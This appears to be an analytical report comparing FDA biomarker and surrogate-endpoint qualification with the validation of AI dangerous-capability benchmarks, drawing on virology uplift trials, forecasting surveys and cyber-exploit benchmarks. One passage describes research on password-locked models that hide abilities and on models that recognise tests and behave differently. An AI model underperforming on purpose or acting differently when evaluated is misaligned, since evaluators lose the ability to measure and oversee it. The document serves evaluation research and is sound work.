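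Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official, thinks people in the field too often confuse validating a measuring method with showing that its measurements predict an outcome. In the Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*, Fakhouri suggests that the FDA should qualify a measuring method once, so that each later applicant has to show only that the measurement predicts the outcome in a particular disease. AI developers would benefit from separating the two steps in the same way, because they can validate their measuring methods now.

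### Three grades of surrogate

American regulators sort surrogate endpoints by how well the evidence supports them:

- A validated surrogate has a clear biological rationale and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. A company can win ordinary approval with it and need not run further studies to show the benefit directly.
- A reasonably likely surrogate has weaker support. It can justify accelerated approval, which is provisional.
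- A candidate surrogate is still under study and can't support approval.

According to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), validation usually takes several randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Exceptions occur when the biomarker is close to being the disease itself. In hepatitis C, regulators accept the absence of detectable virus 12 weeks after treatment as a sign of cure, based largely on evidence from following patients over time.

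The grade also depends on the outcome being predicted. The group lists long-term blood sugar as a validated surrogate for damage to small blood vessels, which can cause blindness or kidney failure in people with diabetes. Doctors who expected rosiglitazone to prevent heart attacks were relying on the same measurement for an outcome for which it had not been validated.

Some validated surrogates stand in for harm, and these are the closest medical analogues to a dangerous capability evaluation. One is the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to activate electrically and reset. Drugs that lengthen it can trigger a rare and sometimes fatal rhythm. Under a 2005 international guideline, a drug passes a dedicated study only if the upper confidence limit for the lengthening is below 10 milliseconds. The measure gives false alarms, since some drugs lengthen the interval considerably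 but rarely cause the rhythm. Regulators accept these false alarms because they would otherwise have to wait for sudden deaths to reveal the risk.

By these standards, every biology benchmark for AI is only a candidate surrogate, even for harmless laboratory work, because nobody has yet run the trials that could raise it to a higher grade. Trials can't be used to raise its grade as a surrogate for catastrophe.

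### How the programme has worked

Few biomarkers have completed the FDA's qualification programme. Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Hurry Up and Wait*, counted 61 projects that the FDA had accepted into the programme by July 2025. About half had not moved past the letter of intent. Only eight had qualified, all under an older version of the process and the last in 2018. None of the five projects on surrogate endpoints had qualified.

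Applicants account for much of the delay. They took a median of 32 months to write the plan for gathering evidence, and 47 months if the biomarker was a surrogate endpoint. The FDA was also slow, taking a median of six months to answer a letter of intent when it aims for three. For the 12 most recent projects in the count, it took more than 13 months.

The record improved at the end of 2025, when the FDA qualified three biomarkers in two months. One was a blood test for liver injury, and another was an AI system that scores samples of diseased liver tissue. The third, bone density at the hip, was the first surrogate endpoint to complete the qualification process. The FDA (2025) accepted it on 19 December as a validated surrogate in trials of osteoporosis drugs. The FDA (2026) counted 11 qualified biomarkers and 63 in development as of 1 January.

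Even an easy case, such as bone density, can take a lot of work. Doctors have measured bone density routinely since the 1980s, and nearly every osteoporosis trial records it along with fractures. According to the Institute for Progress, a group of academics began the project in 2013 and pooled records from more than 150,000 participants in 50 trials. They spent years finding the data, which belonged to many companies and had often changed hands in mergers. They worked alongside their ordinary jobs, with about $2 million in total, whereas a single trial that counts fractures can cost more than $500 million.

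For both spinal and other fractures, at least one measure of bone density had an R squared above 0.65. That is higher than the figure for progression-free survival in the newer colorectal trials, but it leaves up to 35% of the variation unexplained. The FDA evidently does not insist on a near-perfect surrogate. With bone density as the endpoint, a trial may need 500 to 1,000 patients instead of 10,000 or more.

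The context of use also narrowed before the FDA accepted it. The FDA's *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update* (2016) describes a proposal to use bone density scans as a surrogate in people at risk of hip and certain other fractures. The version the FDA accepted specifies the percentage change in total hip bone density after 24 months, measured with one type of X-ray scan, in late-stage trials with women who have postmenopausal osteoporosis and are at risk of fracture. A company testing a drug in men would need a further argument for using the surrogate.

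Caution was justified because, in a 1990s trial, fluoride had raised patients' bone density without preventing fractures. Fluoride changes bone mineral, making bone denser but more brittle, whereas nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that build bone or break it down. The Institute for Progress argues that fluoride was an exception and that today's animal tests would stop such a drug before it reached patients. That is probably right, but the argument works only because researchers know how the other drugs act.

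### Draft guidance and proposals for tiers

The FDA's guidance on the evidence it wants is still a draft from December 2018, labeled "Not for Implementation". The FDA promised a revised draft but appears never to have issued one. It finalized its guidance on the qualification process in November 2020, but its *Biomarker Guidances and Reference Materials* still carries an undated notice that this guidance is out of date and under revision. The newest document is a set of instructions for letters of intent, which the FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) Qualification Programs* dates to February 2026. The framework is therefore a sensible outline to borrow for AI, but it is not a settled standard.

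Several groups want to change the procedure. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) objects that applicants get no formal recognition until they have assembled all the evidence. It proposes four tiers:

| Tier | What the applicant has shown | What the biomarker could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Tool validation | The test measures the biomarker reliably | Collect data in trials |
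| Exploratory recognition | A link to the disease is plausible, with some early evidence | Guide further research |
| Development qualification | The biomarker is associated with the outcome | Help select patients, or serve as a reasonably likely surrogate for a particular drug |
| Full qualification | The evidence holds up across studies or populations | Support decisions about many drugs |

Congress would have to amend the law before the FDA could adopt the tiers. The Pink Sheet's *Tiered, Risk-Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification Utility* reports that the programme may get help sooner from the next agreement on the fees companies pay the FDA, which starts in October 2027.

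Many members of the working group behind the proposal came from drug and biotechnology companies, which would benefit from easier acceptance. A company could also present a low tier to investors or patients as an endorsement. But the idea of recognizing the measuring tool separately has support elsewhere. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review* (2026), a preliminary list of options about biomarkers in applications for single drugs, asks the FDA to explain how it can judge the test separately from what the test predicts. It adds that the burden of proof should depend on how much uncertainty a proposed use leaves.

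For AI, the useful tier would be tool validation. An outside body could certify that a benchmark reliably measures practical knowledge of virology, and say plainly that it had not examined whether that knowledge leads to harm.

### Does an AI benchmark measure what it is meant to measure?

The FDA treats a biomarker test as a system with three parts: the material being measured, the procedure that produces a measurement, and the rules for interpreting that measurement. In an AI evaluation, the material is a particular version of a model. The procedure includes the questions, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts it gets. The rules for interpretation include the answer key, the grader and the pass mark. Laboratories record batch numbers and software versions because a small change can alter a result, and evaluators have the same reason to record the details of each part of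 an evaluation.

Weak elicitation is the most worrying fault because it always makes a model look safer than it is. It lowered GPT-4 Turbo's first scores on software flaws, and in the trial by Zhang and colleagues it still affected novices using the leading models of 2025.

Chemists check for a similar problem by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample and seeing whether the test detects all of it. Evaluators can run a similar check on a model with a known hidden ability. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless a prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without it. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough. If an evaluation team can't recover an ability it knows a model has, it should not put much trust in its other low scores.

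Contaminated questions have the opposite effect and push scores up, because a model can answer from memory if the questions or answers were in its training data. Shanchao Liang and colleagues tested for this in 2025 with SWE-bench, a popular benchmark of software repairs. They gave models the description of a bug, but not the code, and asked which file contained the bug. The best model named the right file up to 76% of the time on the benchmark's own problems, but at most 53% of the time on problems from other software projects. Some of the gap could be because the other projects were harder, but memory is the more likely explanation.

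Contamination of a dangerous capability evaluation mostly leads to needless caution, which is less harmful than missing a real danger. It does more damage when a developer compares models, since a new model trained on the questions can appear to have gained an ability that it lacks. Evaluators can keep the questions private and write new ones from time to time.

Grading errors can raise or lower a score. FutureHouse, a research laboratory in San Francisco, reported in 2025 that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it checked in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. After their own review, the exam's makers estimated the rate of expert disagreement in such subjects at about 18%. Automatic checks of agents' work can be worse. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues found in the same year that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of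 the airline tasks in a customer service benchmark, because doing nothing was sometimes the right outcome. Anthropic also had doubts about its automatic grader for DNA designs.

Errors in the answer key also hide saturation. Suppose 20% of the official answers are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly then scores 80%, so one that scores 78% seems to have room to improve when it has almost none. A score well above 80% would also be a warning, because a model could reach it only by learning the mistakes in the key.

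A benchmark can stop being useful long before models get perfect scores. Mythos 5.1 still misses many questions on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it scores more than twice as high as the average human virologist. If a developer takes precautions once a model matches the experts, a higher score on this test wouldn't change its decision about a model like Mythos 5.1.

Scores also vary by chance. With 300 questions and a score near 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends almost six percentage points either way. For Mythos 5.1's one success in ten on the DNA design test, the interval runs from 0.3% to 45%, if the ten represent a wider range of pathogens. Repeating a test reduces this random error. It does not help with models that recognise a test and behave differently, because every repetition has the same flaw.

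### A context of use for a virology benchmark

An evaluator who had dealt with these faults could write a statement like the one the FDA accepted for bone density. The version below, including its numbers, is invented for illustration.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of 300 private questions about practical virology that the model answers fully correctly, with its safeguards off and with the best of several listed elicitation methods |
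| Kind and grade | Safety measure; candidate surrogate for novices' success at harmless laboratory work |
| Models | New general-purpose models that can read text and images and do not yet have strong safeguards in biology |
| Users | Adults with little or no laboratory training, working without expert help |
| Decision | Whether the developer must add strong biology safeguards and run a laboratory trial before general release |
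| Direction of inference | If the upper end of the 95% confidence interval reaches 22%, the developer takes both precautions. A lower score is not evidence that the model is safe |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or at once if the questions leak or a laboratory trial finds substantial uplift from a model below the line |
| Excluded uses | Clearing a model for release; ranking models above the line; estimating the chance of an attack; judging safeguards; judging help to experts or states; testing specialised biological design models, or models that run laboratory equipment or watch experiments live |

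The 22% threshold is roughly the average score for human virologists. That makes it easy to explain, but nobody has shown that danger begins there. Because the rule uses the upper end of the interval, a model would have to score about 17% or less to stay below the threshold. Asking fewer questions would widen the interval and make the precautions more likely to be triggered, so the rule doesn't reward evaluators for running a small test.

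The statement excludes models that already have strong safeguards because their developers have already acted on the only warning the benchmark could give. The benchmark would be most useful for smaller models and for models whose developers plan to publish the weights. Developers cannot recall published weights, so an early warning that takes little effort to get is worth having even if it is often wrong.

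Very low scores on practical questions make it less likely that a model can give substantial help with laboratory technique, provided the elicitation was good. Developers may therefore object that a model which fails nearly all of these questions can hardly teach a novice to grow a virus, and that a benchmark is not much use to them if it can only be evidence of danger. But the model might still help with planning or persistence, which the questions don't cover, and the superoxide case shows that a measure can stay flat despite a real effect.

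The evaluator can settle this by also running laboratory trials on a random sample of low-scoring models. If several trials showed that any uplift from such models stayed within a limit fixed in advance, the evaluator could ask for a wider context of use, in which a low score counted as evidence for release. The FDA likewise recommends that applicants who lack data start with a narrow use. They can first qualify a biomarker for choosing a dose, for example, and later apply to use it as a trial endpoint.

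### Years to qualify, months to change

The liver-tissue system that qualified in 2025 took five years to get through the process. According to the Pink Sheet, Michael Montalto, who helped guide it through qualification, said that technology changes so fast that a company can't be sure it will have a market at the end. AI developers have even more reason to complain, because a virology benchmark that entered such a process when it was published in 2025 might not finish until 2030, after several generations of models had exceeded every threshold set for it.

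The FDA qualifies a measure for a particular context, so it doesn't have to repeat the qualification for every product. It does not requalify blood pressure for each new pill, for example. An evaluator could likewise approve a test and a decision rule for a particular context once, then run the test, which takes days, on each new model that fits that context and apply the rule to the result.

A benchmark's questions will need replacing more often than the rule. Friends of Cancer Research distinguishes a new context of use from a new way of measuring the same thing, such as a different method of reading genetic material. Laboratories that switch methods have to validate the new one, but the evidence linking the biomarker to the disease still stands. An evaluator replacing benchmark questions could give the old and new sets to the same dozen models. If every model scores about four points lower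 on the new set, the evaluator can lower the threshold by four points. If the gap varies widely from model to model, the new questions are probably measuring something else, and the old evidence does not carry over.

Evaluators can also agree on such changes in advance. The FDA already lets makers of medical devices that contain AI submit a plan listing the updates they expect and how they will test each one. Friends of Cancer Research wants the same arrangement for biomarkers. A plan for the virology benchmark might let evaluators replace up to a third of the questions after a comparison of this kind, and require a new review for larger changes.

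Some of the delay in medicine was also avoidable. The bone density team lost years to contracts and missing files, and the FDA missed its own deadlines. A handful of AI developers hold most of the relevant test results and could share them within weeks. But the bone density team had 50 trials that recorded fractures, and AI developers have almost no laboratory trials to pool. Faster paperwork would speed up analytical validation but do little for the part of validation that depends on outcomes.

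Changes in the models are the harder problem. Osteoporosis researchers can apply their results to a new drug because they know roughly how it acts on bone, and fluoride misled them because it acted differently. Nobody understands in comparable detail how a new AI model helps people. An expiry date is a crude substitute for that understanding, and 12 months may be too long. Evaluators would need new evidence for a model that helps people in a new way, even if they had confirmed the old relationship a month earlier.

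## Biology: from test scores to work in the laboratory

In biology, researchers have studied every step between test scores and harm that they can safely measure. They have tested models on questions and given models to novices working either at a computer or in a real laboratory. The results do not add up to a continuous measurement from test score to harm, but they show roughly where high scores stop leading to practical success.

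### Scores on virology questions

Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. They wanted questions that a web search would not easily answer, such as why an experiment went wrong. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, answered 43.8% of the questions fully correctly. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to their own specialities. Zhang and colleagues note that the leading model outscored 94% of the virologists.

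Scores have risen since. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from a biosecurity non-profit whose staff helped write the test, gives OpenAI's newest model about 61%. The model did equally well on a second version of the test that makes it harder to guess the right statements without knowing the virology, so its score probably reflects real knowledge. But SecureBio left out questions the model refused to answer, so the 61% doesn't show how much of that knowledge the public can get from the model.

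The newest model scored only about three points higher than its predecessor on this test and did worse on two of SecureBio's other biology tests. The larger change came earlier, when models overtook the experts. If novices lacked only this kind of knowledge, a novice with a 2025 model should already have been able to work like a virologist.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues' main result is that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with no scientific training scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, slightly better than the average virologist working without AI. Only ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, took the written and multiple-choice tests, so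 another ten might have scored quite differently.

Models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2%, but novices using models scored 25.3%. Most novices tried to check what the models told them, but those who deferred more tended to score higher. Deferring makes sense on a test where the model is right more often than the novice. It could set a novice back in a laboratory, where someone who follows wrong advice may not discover the mistake for days.

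On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models outscored the best model alone, 27.8% to 21.1%. But a few participants had found exam questions online, which may have helped them.

On one long virology problem, novices scored no better with models (53.4%) than with the internet alone (58.2%). The organisers had given every participant the published paper the problem was based on. Much of the uplift on other tasks may therefore have come from finding and explaining published knowledge, which helps less when someone already has the right document. The evidence for this is weak, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

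### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues, at a research non-profit called Active Site, ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI models before being assigned to a group. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

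Participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and told participants what to achieve, but not how to do it or which materials to choose. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure, which the investigators registered before the trial began, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

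Four of the 77 people with models did so, compared with five of the 76 without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives success rates for the separate tasks:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
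| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The difference in completion was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). If models made no difference, the group with models would still have four or more of the nine finishers by chance about three times in four. The result is therefore no evidence that models helped, and because there were only nine finishers, it is also very little evidence that they didn't.

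People with models completed the work at 0.79 times the rate of those without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This range is wide enough that models could have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. If two more people with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

The investigators had assumed that 18.8% of people would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, and 153 participants would have been enough to detect that gap. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because far fewer people succeeded, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the 95% standard that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, this trial can't clear a model unless people are willing to tolerate more than a tripling of those odds.

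Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It treats AI's effects on the tasks as related but not identical, and allows for some participants being better than others at every task. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated uplift was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A 95% credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right. The probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%.

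Small gains on single tasks can multiply when an attacker has to succeed at all of them. If a model made success 1.42 times as likely on each of three unrelated tasks, completing all three would become 1.42³ = 2.9 times as likely. The tasks in the trial were related, since an able person tends to do well at several, and the estimated ratio for completing the three core tasks was only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

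The investigators chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered. Its most useful result is that models from mid-2025 probably did not raise novices' success on a typical task by more than a factor of about 2.6. This upper limit applies to people with four hours of training in using AI, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading it as a worst case.

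The signs of help were clearer in the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, more people with models than without got past the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. In a statistical analysis that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped was still between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

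Whether these signs matter depends on what happens to people who get further but don't finish. In the DNA task, the group with models was ahead at every step except the last. Some of those people might have finished with another month, which would mean the eight-week limit hid a real effect. Or they may have been stuck where the models couldn't help them. An evaluator who used partial progress as the endpoint would have reported uplift, much as a cancer researcher can report that a treatment shrinks tumours even if it doesn't help patients live longer.

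The trial could have understated the danger in other ways. Forty percent of the people with models never sent one a picture, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, but this comparison is hard to interpret because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

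The trial could also have overstated the danger, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to combine the separate tasks into one project.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Many people attribute the gap between test scores and laboratory results to tacit knowledge, know-how gained through practice that is hard to write down. A model can describe a technique, but a novice still has to carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) takes this view and says that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person.

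In a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day procedure with bacteria. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone. On the first attempt, three people with the model completed the procedure, compared with one person without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A chemical test then confirmed that three people with the model and two without it had made the intended product.

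With groups this small, chance alone would give the model a lead of three to one or better about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the completion rates don't measure how novices would do alone. The researchers' observations are more useful than these rates. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could watch and talk repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), an essay on the pilot, argues that a plausible account of a procedure can do well on a written test even when small mismatches with the equipment on the bench would cause problems in the laboratory.

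But the red button could equally count against the tacit-knowledge explanation, because the model had told the volunteers something false and their manual skill was not at fault. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for such errors in the Active Site trial. Their team, from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

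Rodriguez and colleagues concentrated on the DNA task, where participants had to choose materials and a method at the computer before assembling anything by hand. In the original coding, 56 of the 77 people with models had requested the right materials. Only 12 succeeded, which made the handwork look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options, including wrong ones. When they checked what people used in their last attempt, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 had used the wrong materials and four more the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the handwork.

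The success rate at the hands-on work was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%) rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper figure because the people with the wrong materials might have succeeded less often even with the right ones.

Much of the wrong advice came from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The newer models also give better answers to badly written questions, which matters because novices write many of them.

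A rough calculation suggests how much this could change the result. Sixty people in the group with models got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had chosen correctly and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 of the 77 people in the group (32%) would have completed the DNA task. In fact 16% did, compared with 18% of the group with the internet alone. The uplift on this task would have risen from slightly below 1 to about 1.8, even with no improvement in anyone's manual skill. This is an optimistic estimate of what better advice could do, and people would still have had to complete the other core tasks.

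That finding complicates the use of a benchmark as a surrogate. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the best score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose by 17 points, and the models also stopped making errors that had held back more than a third of the group. Practical help may therefore have risen much more than an evaluator would have predicted from the 2025 trial. The next 17 points could add very little if the remaining obstacles are manual. An evaluator who fitted a line to one generation of models could overestimate or underestimate how much the next generation helps.

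Biologists also dispute how hard the hands-on work is. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object to using one term for every kind of know-how. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and how to follow a procedure reliably in weeks to months, but that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse mainly require the basic skills, so inexperience offers less protection than people assume.

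As evidence, Jia and colleagues point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and that thousands of students, some still at school, take part in a yearly competition to engineer organisms. These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory skills. But most of these students had teachers and could ask someone when an experiment failed, so a person working alone and in secret might not learn as quickly.

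The Active Site trial is better evidence on this point, and it doesn't fit the tacit-knowledge explanation well. Growing cells depends heavily on manual skill and careful observation, yet 55% of novices managed it with the internet alone, far more than the investigators had expected. Models also seemed to help most with this task. They helped least with assembling DNA, which included the most work at a computer. If a lack of manual skill were the main reason for the poor results, the pattern should have been reversed. Skill probably still mattered, since most people failed to assemble the DNA even with the right materials and method.

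A new trial with 2026 models would show how much of the problem was bad advice, but none appears to have been published by early December 2026. Evaluators have instead made their benchmarks more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw data from routine experiments, including ambiguous images and failed runs. These tasks could detect errors that a test of knowledge would miss, but they don't involve novices.

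The lack of trials has more to do with time than money. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, the Virology Capabilities Test $0.4 million, and LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, $2.9 million. But a developer can run an existing benchmark on a new model within days, whereas the trial occupied four people for more than a year.

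Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a compromise in which researchers run a few large trials, find the points where AI changes what people manage to do, and turn those points into tests for every new model. The choice of materials in the DNA task is a good candidate because an evaluator can check the answer without a laboratory, and the trial's records show that the choice mattered.

### Novices or experts?

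Both laboratory trials recruited novices, and some people in biosecurity think this is the wrong group to watch. Experts know what to ask a model and can recognise a bad answer, so they should be able to exploit a new ability before novices can. They argue that a policy that waits for a trial to show that novices can do dangerous work with a model's help will act too late, because experts may by then have had the same help for a year or more.

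Two past cases give the argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with advanced scientific training. The FBI concluded that a senior researcher at an American biodefence laboratory had sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

But novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder if able to. That is 300 of the 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 of the 200,000 or so who might have a doctorate in biology. For the two groups to pose equal danger, each expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. That could be true while novices almost never succeed, but a model that gave them even a small chance would make novices the greater danger. The calculation also assumes that experts are no more likely than others to want to cause harm with biology, which the two historical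 cases make doubtful.

How much a model adds to what experts and novices can already do also matters, but there is little evidence on this. In 2024 OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to answer questions about creating a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. With the model, the experts' accuracy was 0.88 points higher on a ten-point scale and the students' was 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. Both trials tested written work, and experts' plans may succeed more often in a laboratory than novices' plans.

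Evidence from real laboratories suggests that models can help skilled people, but it does not come from a controlled trial of uplift. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 devised changes that made a standard laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. Most scientists seem to get less benefit from AI than that. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

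No published trial appears to have measured experts' uplift in the laboratory. Such a trial is difficult partly because experts differ so much that two small groups may be unequal before it starts. Researchers could instead have each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order, and compare that person's two results. But an expert who has the model first may learn something from it and use that in the second task, which would make the uplift look smaller.

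Until someone runs such a trial, the flat result in novices is weak evidence about people with training. Participants in the Active Site trial often failed because they did not notice bad advice, and a trained biologist would notice more of it. People with an undergraduate degree in biology may be the most important group to study, because they far outnumber experts and already have the basic skills.

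### A judged link between the laboratory and an outbreak

Even if a new trial found a large effect, a developer would still need to know what that meant for the chance of an epidemic, which no experiment can show. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried asking people to estimate this. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

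The survey's respondents first forecast the results of the Active Site trial, which they had not yet seen. Their median forecasts were that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, with 8% and 16%. Each group was small, so this ranking is uncertain, but nearly everyone expected models to help more than they did.

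Respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. After learning the trial's results, 65 people answered again, of whom 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues then asked what people would think if someone repeated the trial with newer models and got a different result. The median answers give a rough curve:

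| Imagined share of novices completing the core tasks | Median chance of a large outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% with models, 5% without | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold uplift in laboratory success therefore roughly doubles the judged risk of an outbreak. Risk rises more slowly because a capable person must also want to cause harm, obtain materials and avoid getting caught, and because some outbreaks would have nothing to do with AI.

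The curve covers the part of the chain where nobody can estimate a trial-level R squared, and an evaluator can combine it with estimates from the measured links. Suppose that, given a new model's benchmark scores, an evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that novices would complete the core tasks at the old rate of 5%, and a 20% chance that they would complete them at 25%. The judged risk is then 0.8 × 0.3% + 0.2 × 0.7% = 0.38%. Without the curve, the evaluator could say that better laboratory results imply a higher risk, but not how much higher.

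However, the curve reflects the opinions of people who had just been wrong by a factor of five about the part of the chain that researchers can measure. Researchers can't check these people's estimates for the rest of the chain in the same way. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold spread. By comparison, the credible interval for uplift in the Active Site trial spans a factor of about 3.5. Even a perfect laboratory trial would therefore not resolve most of the uncertainty about harm.

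Answers to the second survey were closer together, which Parry and colleagues take as a sign of growing consensus. But by then respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so they may have moved towards the middle without learning more about the risk. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a lower risk of an outbreak than the rest, with a median of 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards, but predicting one trial well is weak evidence that they can predict epidemics.

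Respondents estimated how likely an outbreak would be in a world where a trial had found a fivefold uplift. In that world, models would probably be better at many other things, experts might be getting more help too, and governments might have tightened the rules in response. The rise from 0.3% to 0.7% includes all of these effects, so it isn't an estimate of how much risk a developer would add by releasing one model or remove by holding it back.

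The forecasts for future trials may already need revising. The median respondent expected only 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Respondents made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues reported how many participants had failed because of errors that newer models no longer make.

Developers who ignore the curve because it rests on opinion still have to rely on their own. A developer that releases a model after a laboratory trial that showed little or no effect has judged the remaining risk acceptable, usually without writing down a number that others could dispute.

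## Cyber attacks and persuasion, where outcomes can be counted

For cyber attacks and persuasion, evaluators can compare test results with real outcomes, although most of those outcomes are far milder than a catastrophe. Cyber attacks happen every day, and companies, governments and security firms record many of them. Persuasion is even easier to observe, because researchers can ask people's opinions before and after a conversation and see whether they then give money or sign a petition. Biosecurity researchers have no record of AI-assisted epidemics, so they have to rely on forecasts for the last step from a test to an epidemic.

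CSIS gives two reasons why harm from AI is appearing in cybersecurity first. An attack takes place entirely online, so a model can carry out most of it without anyone handling materials. Developers can also check automatically whether code works, which makes the relevant skills easy to train.

### Scores beside outcomes

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained it to find and confirm exploitable software flaws while staying within the scope researchers set.

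*ExploitGym* (2026) describes one of the main tests of such models, with 898 tasks built from real flaws in ordinary programs, in a browser component and in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. The model has to turn a known flaw into a working exploit, code that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent. GPT-6 Cyber succeeded in 48.5% of tasks and its predecessor in 32.1%, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Real attackers face more obstacles than these tasks include. OpenAI describes another of its tests as harder than ExploitGym because more of the software's defences stay on and the model gets less information about the flaw.

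OpenAI also tried the model on software that people use. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. An attacker would need ordinary access to a machine before using the Linux exploits to take full control of it.

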